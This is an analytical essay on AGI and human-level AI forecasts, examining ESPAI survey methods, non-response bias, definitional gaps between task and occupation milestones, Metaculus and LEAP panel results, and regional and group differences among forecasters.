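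Because each ESPAI survey uses both framings, the wording can't explain why the date changed from one survey to the next. Even the 34-year figure from 2023 was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The surveys are therefore better evidence for a shift in researchers' expectations toward earlier dates than for any particular year.

The researchers also asked participants a less direct question: how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. Hanson had asked about ten experts a similar question, and their answers implied 200 to 400 years. But he had asked about the past twenty years, whereas the participants had worked in their areas for a median of only five, so the new figure relies heavily on a short and unusually successful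 period.

The 19-year projection and the 24 years that participants gave for HLMI measure different things, although the figures are close. HLMI requires machines to be better at every task, so it can't arrive until the slowest area has caught up, and half of the areas would take longer than 19 years. But the projection ignores any acceleration, and 60% of participants thought progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the date much further than any of these differences, to 2116.

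### How far apart the answers are

The published chart of the 2023 forecast has a narrow band around the averaged curve, marking a 95% confidence interval. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, not how much the participants disagreed. AI Impacts calculated that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Surveying more people narrows the confidence interval but doesn't reduce the disagreement.

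The raw answers show the spread better. In the fixed-probabilities group, the middle 70% of people thought HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving by some year between 2030 and 2073, or 7 to 50 years away. In the fixed-years group, the middle 70% gave HLMI a 4% to 75% chance of arriving within 20 years. So about one person in seven gave it a chance of 4% or less by 2043, and about as many gave it 75% or more.

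The participants don't seem to have realized how far apart they were. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

For these reasons, the reanalysis recommends replacing the single median year with two points on the pooled curve and, if there is space, the range of opinion at each. Including the range makes readers less likely to assume that the experts agree. The reanalysis's own summary, which combines the questions about tasks and occupations, gives a pooled chance of 20% for 2048 and 80% for 2103. The middle half of participants gave answers from 1% to 60% for the first year and from 25% to 100% for the second.

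A range still depends on the method used to pool the answers. The averaged curve for HLMI rises from 20% to 80% over 79 years, from 2031 to 2110. The median-based curve in the reanalysis takes only 55 years, even though it covers two questions with very different answers. The narrower range doesn't mean anyone had become more confident. Some of the spread also comes from the questions' wording, so it overstates how much people would disagree if they had all answered the same question. According to the reanalysis, a purist might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". Even so, a range is more informative than 2047 alone, as long as whoever quotes it also gives the method.

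### The people who did not answer

About 15% of the people the researchers reached in 2023 took part, which is not unusual for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and it implied a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025 to answer critics of the method, adds that a more recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. But a normal response rate can still bias the result if the people who decline hold different views from those who accept.

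The researchers tried to prevent this with a vague invitation that described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. In 2022 Grace had also tried different logos and affiliations in the invitation to raise the response rate. The logos made no real difference, and any effect of the affiliations looked like chance. This suggests that few people took part because they recognized an organization linked to AI safety, although the test was not a careful experiment.

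They also checked whether people left the survey after seeing its topic. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and at least 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. Another 492 people, 15% of everyone who opened the survey, left without answering anything, but a group that small could have had only a modest effect on the results.

Enthusiasts did not dominate the sample either. Only 7.6% of participants had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, and 10.3% had a particular interest in its effects on society. By contrast, many of the answers in earlier polls came from people at AGI conferences.

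For the 2023 survey, the researchers looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not responded. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who responded expected HLMI earlier than other respondents did. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

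Most of these checks were designed to test whether people worried about human extinction were more likely to take part, as critics had suspected. AI Impacts has a good answer to those critics, since participants who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as the whole group. That result doesn't rule out bias in the HLMI date. Researchers who think that HLMI is centuries away, or that nobody can sensibly forecast it, may have little interest in a 15-minute survey about the future of AI. If such researchers were spread evenly across genders and regions, comparing those groups would not reveal the bias.

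A small difference of this kind would matter because so many people did not answer. If participants gave HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047, and everyone else would have given it 40%, the average for all the researchers invited would be 41.5%, and their median year would be later than 2047. The survey does not rule out this error or one of the same size in the other direction.

In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they were declining. Only 12 of the tens of thousands of people invited gave a reason, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from such research. As a stronger test, Grace has suggested paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the extra participants give different answers.

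Even if every researcher invited to a survey answered, the result would still depend on who was invited. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Some of that optimism probably comes from who decides to become an AI researcher, and paying more of them to answer would not remove it.

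## How the definition of the milestone moves the date

The 2023 ESPAI's median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor, a gap of 69 years. AI Impacts randomly assigned the questions to people from the same pool, so the gap comes almost entirely from the questions themselves. The order of the dates also contradicts the definitions, under which full automation should come no later than HLMI.

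### Every task and every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked one group about HLMI, which covers every task, and another about full automation, which covers every occupation. The standard was otherwise the same, since they asked both groups about machines that are better and cheaper than human workers and told both to ignore adoption.

A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, operating and talking to patients. If machines did every one of these better and more cheaply than surgeons, they could also do the whole job, because coordinating the tasks is itself a task. The same is true of every other occupation, so HLMI would bring full automation with it. Full automation wouldn't necessarily bring HLMI, since a machine could be better than surgeons at the job as a whole but slightly worse at one task. A consistent forecaster would therefore give full automation at least as high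 a probability as HLMI in every year. The pooled forecasts break this rule from the start, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 but a 10% chance of full automation only by 2037.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap between the HLMI and full automation dates appears in all three surveys, so one unusual sample can't explain it. The full automation date has also been much less steady. Between 2016 and 2022 it moved 28 years later, while the HLMI date hardly changed. By 2023 it had moved 48 years earlier.

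Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in how they asked the questions. One is that only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others could allow for one and name a later date.

This effect looks too small to explain the actual answers. If participants gave such an event a one in ten chance of preventing full automation, the median would move only from 2047 to the 2050s. The pooled forecast puts the chance of HLMI by 2037 at roughly one in three, but the chance of full automation by then at only 10%. To produce that gap, participants would have had to be extremely pessimistic, expecting disruption to prevent full automation in about two-thirds of the cases in which machines would otherwise be ready by 2037.

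The other difference, the questions asked beforehand, is a more promising explanation. Before participants gave a date for full automation, they gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and give a date for that too, so they had a very hard case in mind when they reached the main question. The HLMI question wasn't preceded by questions like these. Both milestones depend on whatever machines learn to do last, but someone who reads "every task" and pictures ordinary tasks will give too early a date.

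Another answer in the same survey supports this explanation. The pooled date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem was about 2050, three years after the HLMI date, even though HLMI includes solving such problems. A date for every task should be later than the date for any one of them. The standard for single tasks was also looser, because a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build the system within a year. The difference is small, and different people answered the two questions, but at least part of the error seems to lie in the 2047 figure, which is too early for what the same group of researchers believed about hard tasks.

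Participants may also have thought about adoption despite the instructions. A hospital replacing its surgeons is easier to imagine than a machine "doing every task", and a person who pictures the hospital may think about patients, unions and laws. A future survey could separate these explanations by asking one group to name the hardest task before giving an HLMI date.

### Tasks, people, cost and use

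Definitions of human-level AI differ in whether they refer to tasks or occupations. They also differ in how many tasks the machine must do, which people it must match, whether it needs a body, how much it may cost, whether it must be in use, and who decides when it has been achieved.

In *AGI/Singularity*, a collection of forecasts published by the technology research firm AIMultiple, Dilmegani summarizes two surveys that define the milestone as machines handling just under 100% of tasks. In 2019, Baobao Zhang asked 296 experts when machines would surpass the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and half expected this before 2060. In 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher asked 165 experts when machines would do 99% of the tasks people are paid for at least as well as an average person, and half expected this before 2068.

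The higher share of tasks has the later date, as expected. But the 2016 ESPAI's milestone required every task, and its date was 2061, seven years before the date for 99%. Differences in samples and wording between surveys can evidently affect the date more than a real difference in difficulty does.

Defining the milestone as a share of tasks also doesn't specify how long those tasks take. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* proposes grading systems by the length of the tasks on which they beat people. A "1-month AGI" would beat people at work such as founding a startup, supervising a large project or writing a new operating system, and a "1-year AGI" would beat them at basically everything. Most tasks in a working day are short, so a machine could pass a 90% threshold while failing at projects that take people months.

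A single forecaster's date can move by years depending on which humans AI must match. Shane Legg expects AI to match an average person around 2028, but he allows roughly a decade for full AGI, which would also match major scientific and artistic achievements. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets a standard between these two, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities and measures them with adapted psychological tests. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57%.

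*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" can't serve as a definition, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to compare or how much time and money each side may use. This is a fair objection to the phrase alone, but less so to the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, who specify the abilities and the tests. However, they leave out physical work and economic value, so a system could score 100% and still be far from HLMI.

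Requiring machines to be cheaper than people can by itself add years to a forecast. If a machine can first do a job at a thousand times a worker's wage, and its running cost halves every year, it will take ten years to become cheaper than the worker. Two forecasters who agree about everything else will then give dates a decade apart if one counts the first demonstration and the other waits until the machine is cheaper. Müller and Bostrom set no limit on cost in their poll and got a median of 2040, while the 2016 ESPAI required machines to be cheaper and got 2061. However, ESPAI also asked about every task instead of "most professions" and required machines to beat people instead of matching them, so it is unclear how much of the 21-year difference is due to cost.

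Two Microsoft executives illustrate the difference between capability and use. Dilmegani reports that Mustafa Suleyman, head of the company's AI division, said in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, has said that 10% economic growth in the developed world would be a sign of AGI. Suleyman's forecast could come true in 2027 with such growth still many years away, because firms would first have to reorganize their work around the new systems. Dilmegani adds that Nadella had a commercial reason to prefer a definition that put AGI later, because its arrival would have ended an exclusive partnership with OpenAI.

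Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, give a rough size for this difference. Aldred and Barnett (2023) asked users *When will we have transformative AI?*, a question about AI's larger effects, and the median answer in February 2026 was May 2040. The median that month for the first general AI system was April 2033, according to a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki. The seven-year gap fits the idea that effects on society follow capability after a delay, although only 169 people had answered the first question and about 1,800 the second.

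Metaculus users also expect people to keep working after AGI exists. Their median forecast is that five years later, about 40% of the US population covered by the employment statistics will still have jobs. Only 28 people made this forecast, and the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 18% to 56%.

### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus has separate questions for "weakly general" AI and "general" AI. Each requires a single system to pass a different set of four tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes the criteria for the weaker system, and *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarizes those for the stronger one.

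| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who ask hard questions |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 600 or more on the math SAT, a US college entrance exam | High accuracy on a multiple-choice test covering many fields |
| Further test | Problems in understanding sentences | 90% on interview-level programming problems |
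| Last test | The video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, without excessive training | Assembling a 1:8 scale model car |
| Who could pass | A typical college-educated person | At least some people |
| Median, autumn 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The middle half of the Metaculus forecast runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weaker system and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the stronger one. The medians are a little over three years apart. The most obvious reason is that the stronger system must assemble a model car, which requires a robot, but it must also pass a longer Turing test and a broader exam.

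The gap between the forecast dates for the weaker and stronger systems has halved in about a year. In October 2025, the date for the weaker system was August 2027, and the median for the stronger one, from Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, was October 2033, six years later. Since then, the date for the weaker system has barely changed, while the date for the stronger one has moved more than three years earlier, to 15 April 2030 in a Metaculus reading taken after 10 November 2026.

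The site's users also give a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, a few months before even the newest date for general AI. Taken literally, the users expect a superintelligence before a system that can build a model car and pass three exams. Adding two medians is a rough method, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. But some users may think that a superintelligent system could exist for a while without a suitable robot, or before anyone tests it on a model car.

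Sarma and colleagues say that the platform's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI, because a forecasting site needs narrow tests that someone can check. This is true of the exams, which a system could pass without being able to hold a job. The model car test may set a higher bar, because software that could do every office job would not qualify until somebody connected it to a capable robot.

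### Who rules that it has arrived

The rules for weakly general AI, as Our World in Data (2023) reproduced them, accept either a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers that their system could pass. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. For the stronger system, Metaculus's administrators judge the Turing test. Forecasters therefore have to predict when someone will run the tests and how the judges will rule, as well as what a machine can do.

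The forecast date for weakly general AI has stopped coming closer. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that the median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was January 2026. That month passed, and the question is still open. The median was April 2027 in September 2025 and is now almost five months later. The testing requirement may help to explain this, because a system could have the required abilities for a long time before anyone tried it on a forty-year-old video game and a Turing test under the right conditions.

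For other milestones, the company that builds the system decides whether it qualifies. Altman said in 2026 that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. He was using the company's own definition of AGI, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. By contrast, under the Forecasting Research Institute's question, AGI has arrived once most of the institute's panelists agree that it exists.

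*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains the risk in definitions based on beating people at a set of tasks. The party making the claim can choose the tasks and can widen or narrow the set afterwards. One company can therefore design the test, run it on its own system and grade the results, although this doesn't make the result false.

In August 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 9% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027. Dilmegani lists this figure as the chance that OpenAI *achieves* AGI, which is a different event. An announcement should be easier to verify than an ability, but even an announcement can be hard to date. OpenAI's "AGI era" launch in September 2026 left it unclear whether the company had formally declared AGI.

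### How definitions change in the retelling

Dilmegani's collection does this on a larger scale. The November 2026 edition is subtitled "10,000 Predictions Analyzed", a total made up of more than 6,000 survey participants, 3,900 forecasts from prediction platforms and the views of 18 individuals. For each year, Dilmegani plots a weighted average of the forecasts in each category on a chart that he says shows the anticipated year of the Singularity.

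Few of those people were asked about the Singularity, because only Emerj's small poll used the word. The others gave dates for machines that can do most professions, 90% of tasks, 99% of tasks or every task, or for when a panel would agree that AGI exists. Averaging these answers doesn't give a date for any of the events. Dilmegani can put them on one chart because he treats "singularity" and "AGI" as the same thing, which leaves out the question of what happens after human-level AI.

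Smaller errors add to the confusion. Dilmegani lists 550 participants for Müller and Bostrom's poll, but about 550 people were invited and only 170 responded. His entry for the 2023 ESPAI gives 2047 and leaves out 2116. His answer to when AGI will arrive is "between late 2020s and early 2030s", although he reports that most of the surveys put the 50% date between 2047 and 2061. The earlier dates come from prediction platforms and company leaders. A reader who sees "10,000 predictions" next to the early 2030s could easily think that thousands of scientists had named those years.

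Press coverage changed the forecasts further. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, based on a February 2025 edition, reported that scientists generally expected the Singularity before 2040. The same article gives a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2061. It also describes the 2023 ESPAI as suggesting that AGI will arrive "by 2040 at the latest". That is seven years earlier than the survey's date, and the survey gave only an even chance of arrival by then. The year 2040 may have come from AIMultiple itself, since Dilmegani wrote in *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* in May 2025 that current surveys pointed to around 2040.

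Popular Mechanics went further in a story about the same analysis, which a blog reposted in September 2025 as *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2025). According to the story, most respondents expected AGI within the next half-century. The six-month forecast came from one person, the chief executive of Anthropic. The headline attributed this forecast to "scientists" and changed AGI to the Singularity. By January 2026 the story had a new title, *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2026). Both headlines point to the spring of 2026, so the change seems to reflect the passage of time rather than new evidence.

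Specialists also substitute one definition for another. In the summary of their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues correctly describe HLMI as machines that outperform people at every task. But when they discuss the 69-year gap in the chapter on forecasting methods, they use Müller and Bostrom's older definition of HLMI, which only requires a machine to do most professions as well as a typical person. They also write that full automation of labor requires economic deployment, although ESPAI participants were told to ignore adoption when answering that question.

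Both slips make the gap look reasonable, because machines that do most jobs adequately could well arrive decades before machines that have taken over all jobs in practice. Readers of the chapter would have little reason to suspect that the survey asked about two nearly identical events and got contradictory answers. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models wrote most of the report's prose. They list conflated concepts among the errors they had to correct in the drafts, and they may have missed this one.

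### Disagreement under a single definition

Sarma and colleagues find that definitions account for some of the disagreement about dates, but that much of it remains when people use the same definition and have the same information. Even people who work in the same organization and have similar training often reach very different conclusions.

The ESPAI answers support them. Even among people who saw the same HLMI question in the same framing, the middle 70% of answers spanned 43 years, compared with three years between Metaculus's two questions and seven between general and transformative AI. Of the gaps above, only the one between tasks and occupations is larger than 43 years.

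Forecasts can also differ when the definition is much more detailed. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has run a copy of Metaculus's general AI question under the same rules, and its expected year is 2036. The Metaculus median has stayed between April 2030 and October 2033 since the autumn of 2025. Part of the difference arises because Manifold's figure is an average, not a median. The rest presumably comes from who takes part and when they last updated their forecasts.

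Still, participants who read the same wording may have different events in mind. If some took "every task" literally and others pictured typical office work, part of the 43-year span comes from disagreement about the definition. Nobody can tell from the answers alone how large that part is.

Sarma and colleagues identify three substantive disputes: whether current methods can produce AGI, how fast society will adopt it, and how fast capability will grow as AI takes over research. A definition that counts only feasibility removes the dispute about adoption. The dispute about capability growth matters most for superintelligence, though it also affects the date of AGI if AI is already doing much of the research. The dispute about current methods remains under almost any definition. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought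 scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI, while the leaders of several AI companies expect AGI within a few years.

Adam Khoja, one of the creators of the ten-part test from Hendrycks and colleagues, and Laura Hiscott used the test to forecast a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and 80% by 2030. They expect ordinary research to close most of the remaining gaps, such as those in visual reasoning and hearing. The exception is long-term memory. Current models don't retain what they learn from one session to the next, and Khoja and Hiscott think fixing this will take at least one breakthrough. They are optimistic because the major labs have made it a priority. A skeptic could accept their definition and all their scores but still doubt their dates, because it is hard to predict when a breakthrough will come.

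## How forecasts differ between communities

Wording, timing and pooling can all change a forecast date, so the best evidence of real disagreement between communities comes from studies that ask several groups the same question at about the same time. Few such studies exist. The largest is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025.

### The LEAP panel

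LEAP began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate forecasts in geopolitical tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the US public. Many of the public participants had been especially engaged in earlier research. The institute weights the public group's answers to match the national population, but this may not correct for that engagement.

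Every month the panelists answer a new set of questions, called a wave, and explain their reasoning in writing. The team bases some questions on the panelists' earlier answers. For example, it explained in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* that it had asked for a list of AI's cognitive limitations and used the most common answers to write a forecasting question for the next wave. The institute plans to score the forecasts as the outcomes become known, so it should eventually learn which groups forecast best.

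In the first three waves, the institute compared each pair of the four expert groups on every question where one answer clearly meant more AI progress than another, which gave 408 comparisons. Only 32 of these (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The panel's answers support neither the common assumption that economists doubt AI progress nor the one that employees of AI companies expect it to be fast. But with about 70 people in most groups and widely scattered answers, the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

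Superforecasters gave much the same answers as the experts in 69% of cases, and when they differed, they usually expected less progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases and more in 21%.

By spring 2026, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR, which tests AI models. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

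The three groups' forecasts for the near future were much closer. They expected that by the end of 2026 the longest tasks a model could do at that success rate would take a person 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours respectively, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The public's two answers are hard to reconcile, because they imply that this length would double in eight months and then take about ten years to grow from 3 hours to 8.

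### The AGI question of 2026

In the same wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional at the 90th percentile did in 2025. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

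This milestone is easier to reach than HLMI because the system need not do physical work, may fail at a tenth of the tasks, and may cost more than a person. It is arguably harder in one respect, since the system must beat very good professionals. A footnote to the institute's summary instead defines the milestone as a system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a harder milestone, so a reader who relied on the footnote would apply the panel's dates to the wrong one.

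The experts' median forecast was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047, so the two groups are only three years apart when they use the same definition.

Both median years are conditional on agreement before 2100. With an 80% chance of agreement by then, the unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so linear interpolation puts their unconditional median at about 2057. If the superforecasters' answers have a similar spread, their unconditional median is about 2054.

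The 2057 date is approximate partly because it relies on a straight line. The experts' forecast takes 11 years to rise from 25% to 50% and 15 years from 50% to 75%. The yearly chance therefore seems to be falling, so the forecast may reach 62.5% slightly before 2057.

Combining the median answers to two separate questions creates a larger uncertainty. In a hypothetical panel of three, one person is certain that AGI will come and gives 2050 as her median year. Another gives it an 80% chance, with a median of 2035 if it comes, and the third gives it a 50% chance, with a conditional median of 2080. The panel's medians are 80% and 2050, the same as the real ones. But the first person's unconditional median is 2050, the second's might be around 2040, and the third reaches 50% only in 2100. The middle date is 2050, seven years earlier than the calculated 2057. Other combinations of answers would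 make it later than 2057.

The panelists also had to forecast when the panel would vote that AGI exists. AGI might exist for years before most of them accept it, or they might accept a system that falls short of the definition. The institute planned to run LEAP for three years, so anyone who names 2050 has to imagine a panel still voting decades later.

Even so, LEAP's experts gave a later date than the AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI, although the researchers answered more than two years earlier about a milestone that was harder in most respects. LEAP's conditional date is three years later than the ESPAI's 2047, and its unconditional date is about ten years later. Neither comparison is exact, because the ESPAI participants could answer "never" but had to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. The institute also reports medians, whereas Grace and colleagues averaged probability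 curves.

### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's use of votes had already caused confusion in its first wave. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say at that time that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute reported these predicted vote shares as probabilities, including a 23% chance of a world in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes prize-worthy novels.

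Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning the election.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She thinks 80% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 10% will choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

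0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%

which is almost twice her probability. This is also her best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which penalizes squared errors. If the institute penalized absolute errors instead, her best answer would be 10%, because that is the share she thinks most likely.

Nobody can convert the published averages back into probabilities, because some panelists probably misread the question. One superforecaster admitted misreading it, and the institute's own team had confused the two quantities in its report.

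The institute accepted the criticism, and by 2 December 2025 it had rewritten the passage to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But it defended the question itself, arguing that a direct forecast of progress would be hard to score because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas the panelists' votes can be counted. One member of the team added that the report's main findings were based on several kinds of evidence and did not depend on this question. Titotal agreed that the criticism did not invalidate the rest of the report, but recommended also asking for a direct probability, since this was one of the few questions about AI progress in general.

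Bouchard also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious for the lowest option. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. A panelist who expected AI to stagnate had no matching option, and the descriptions may have raised panelists' idea of normal progress. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match and that some believed the slow scenario had already arrived. In May 2026 METR found that a model could do three-hour software tasks with 80% success, so the software part of the scenario no longer looks extreme, though the descriptions could still have affected the answers people gave in 2025.

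The AGI question doesn't have this problem. The 80% is a true probability, but it is the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree in a vote.

### Researchers from Asia and North America

The largest gap between groups that answered the same question comes from the 2016 ESPAI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, reports that researchers from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years (about 2046), while those from North America gave it the same chance within 74 years (about 2090). The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most participants, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

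Researchers "from Asia" are those who took their undergraduate degree there. Many of them had moved to other continents by 2016, so the figures compare researchers by where they began their training rather than where they worked.

The gap also remained after the researchers accounted for other differences. They modelled the logarithm of each respondent's median number of years using region, gender, seniority, citations and question framing. With the other factors held constant, respondents with North American degrees predicted a wait about 2.9 times as long as those with Asian degrees, and respondents with European degrees predicted one about 1.7 times as long. Seniority and citations made no significant difference. The fixed-probabilities framing shortened the predicted wait by about 30%, a smaller effect than either regional difference.

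However, the regional gap varied greatly between milestones, as the median number of years for occupations shows.

| Milestone | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| Full automation of labor | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

North American researchers expected to wait twice as long as Asian researchers for the automation of retail sales, but hardly any longer for truck driving. European researchers gave the earliest date for the automation of AI research. The gap between regions therefore varied by task, and Asian researchers did not always expect automation soonest. Some of this variation is probably chance, because only 97 people across all regions answered the question about full automation.

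In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers from Asia again gave earlier HLMI dates than researchers from North America. But the 11-year difference in 2023 is between Asia and all other regions combined, so it isn't directly comparable with the 44-year gap in 2016.

The gap between Asian and North American forecasts has almost certainly narrowed since 2016, based on a rough calculation from the sample sizes that Grace and colleagues report. In 2023, 624 people from Asia answered the HLMI question, along with 499 from Europe, 414 from North America and 72 from elsewhere. If Europeans and people from elsewhere gave the same dates as Asians, North Americans' dates would have to be about 26 years later than Asians' (11 × 985 / 414) to make the combined non-Asian group 11 years later. Medians don't average this neatly, and the figure would be higher if Europeans gave earlier dates than Asians, but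 Asia had the earliest forecast of any region in the 2023 results.

As in 2016, time in the field and number of citations had no significant effect on forecasts in 2023. A researcher's region therefore predicted their forecast better than their experience or citation count did.

### AI researchers, roboticists and the public

In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked three groups a question about HLMI almost identical to the one in the ESPAI. AI Impacts lists the median answers.

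| Group | People | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The two expert groups' forecasts were only four years apart, although roboticists work directly on the physical tasks that machines find difficult. Machine learning researchers in the 2016 ESPAI gave a similar median of 2057. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* treats the agreement as a sign that experts in neighboring fields hold similar views, and it finds the differences much smaller than the gap between forecasts from Asia and North America.

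Non-experts gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2039, 22 years earlier than the AI experts' date of 2061, and a 90% chance of arriving by 2060.

On LEAP's software question, by contrast, the public's date was seven years later than the experts'. This may not conflict with Walsh's result, since a person can expect software tasks to take a long time and still have no clear idea of how much harder HLMI would be. Walsh's non-experts also may not have been typical of the public. Surveys have found the public expecting AI both earlier and later than experts do, so neither finding is safe to generalize.

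People who work on AGI also predict earlier dates than other AI researchers. In AI Impacts' collection of public predictions, their medians were 2033 and 2051 respectively, with futurists close to the AGI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that the most optimistic members of the two research groups were about five years apart, but the least optimistic were at least sixty years apart. The groups therefore differed mainly in how many members expected a very long wait.

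Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, found that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. The figures are less reliable than they sound, partly because a colleague of Grace's sorted the predictors quickly, mostly from his own knowledge of the fields. He probably knew some of their dates already, and he may have been more inclined to call someone a futurist if they sounded confident about futuristic technology. The predictors also chose their own definitions and made their statements over at least 12 years.

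Müller and Bostrom's poll gives a better comparison because everyone answered the same question within about two years of each other. The median forecast was 2040 among participants at the AGI conferences and 2050 among the most-cited AI authors. Under a common definition, the gap is therefore ten years instead of eighteen.

### Five kinds of expert

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares five groups' forecasts of the year by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving.

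| Group | Date of forecast | Milestone | 25% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | Unclear | 2026 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | HLMI | About 2032 |
| Metaculus users | January 2025 | Metaculus's general AI | 2027 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Metaculus's general AI | 2047 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | Metaculus's general AI | About 2029 |

Samotsvety is a forecasting team with a strong record, and its members have studied AI more closely than most superforecasters have. The superforecasters in the table are 33 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

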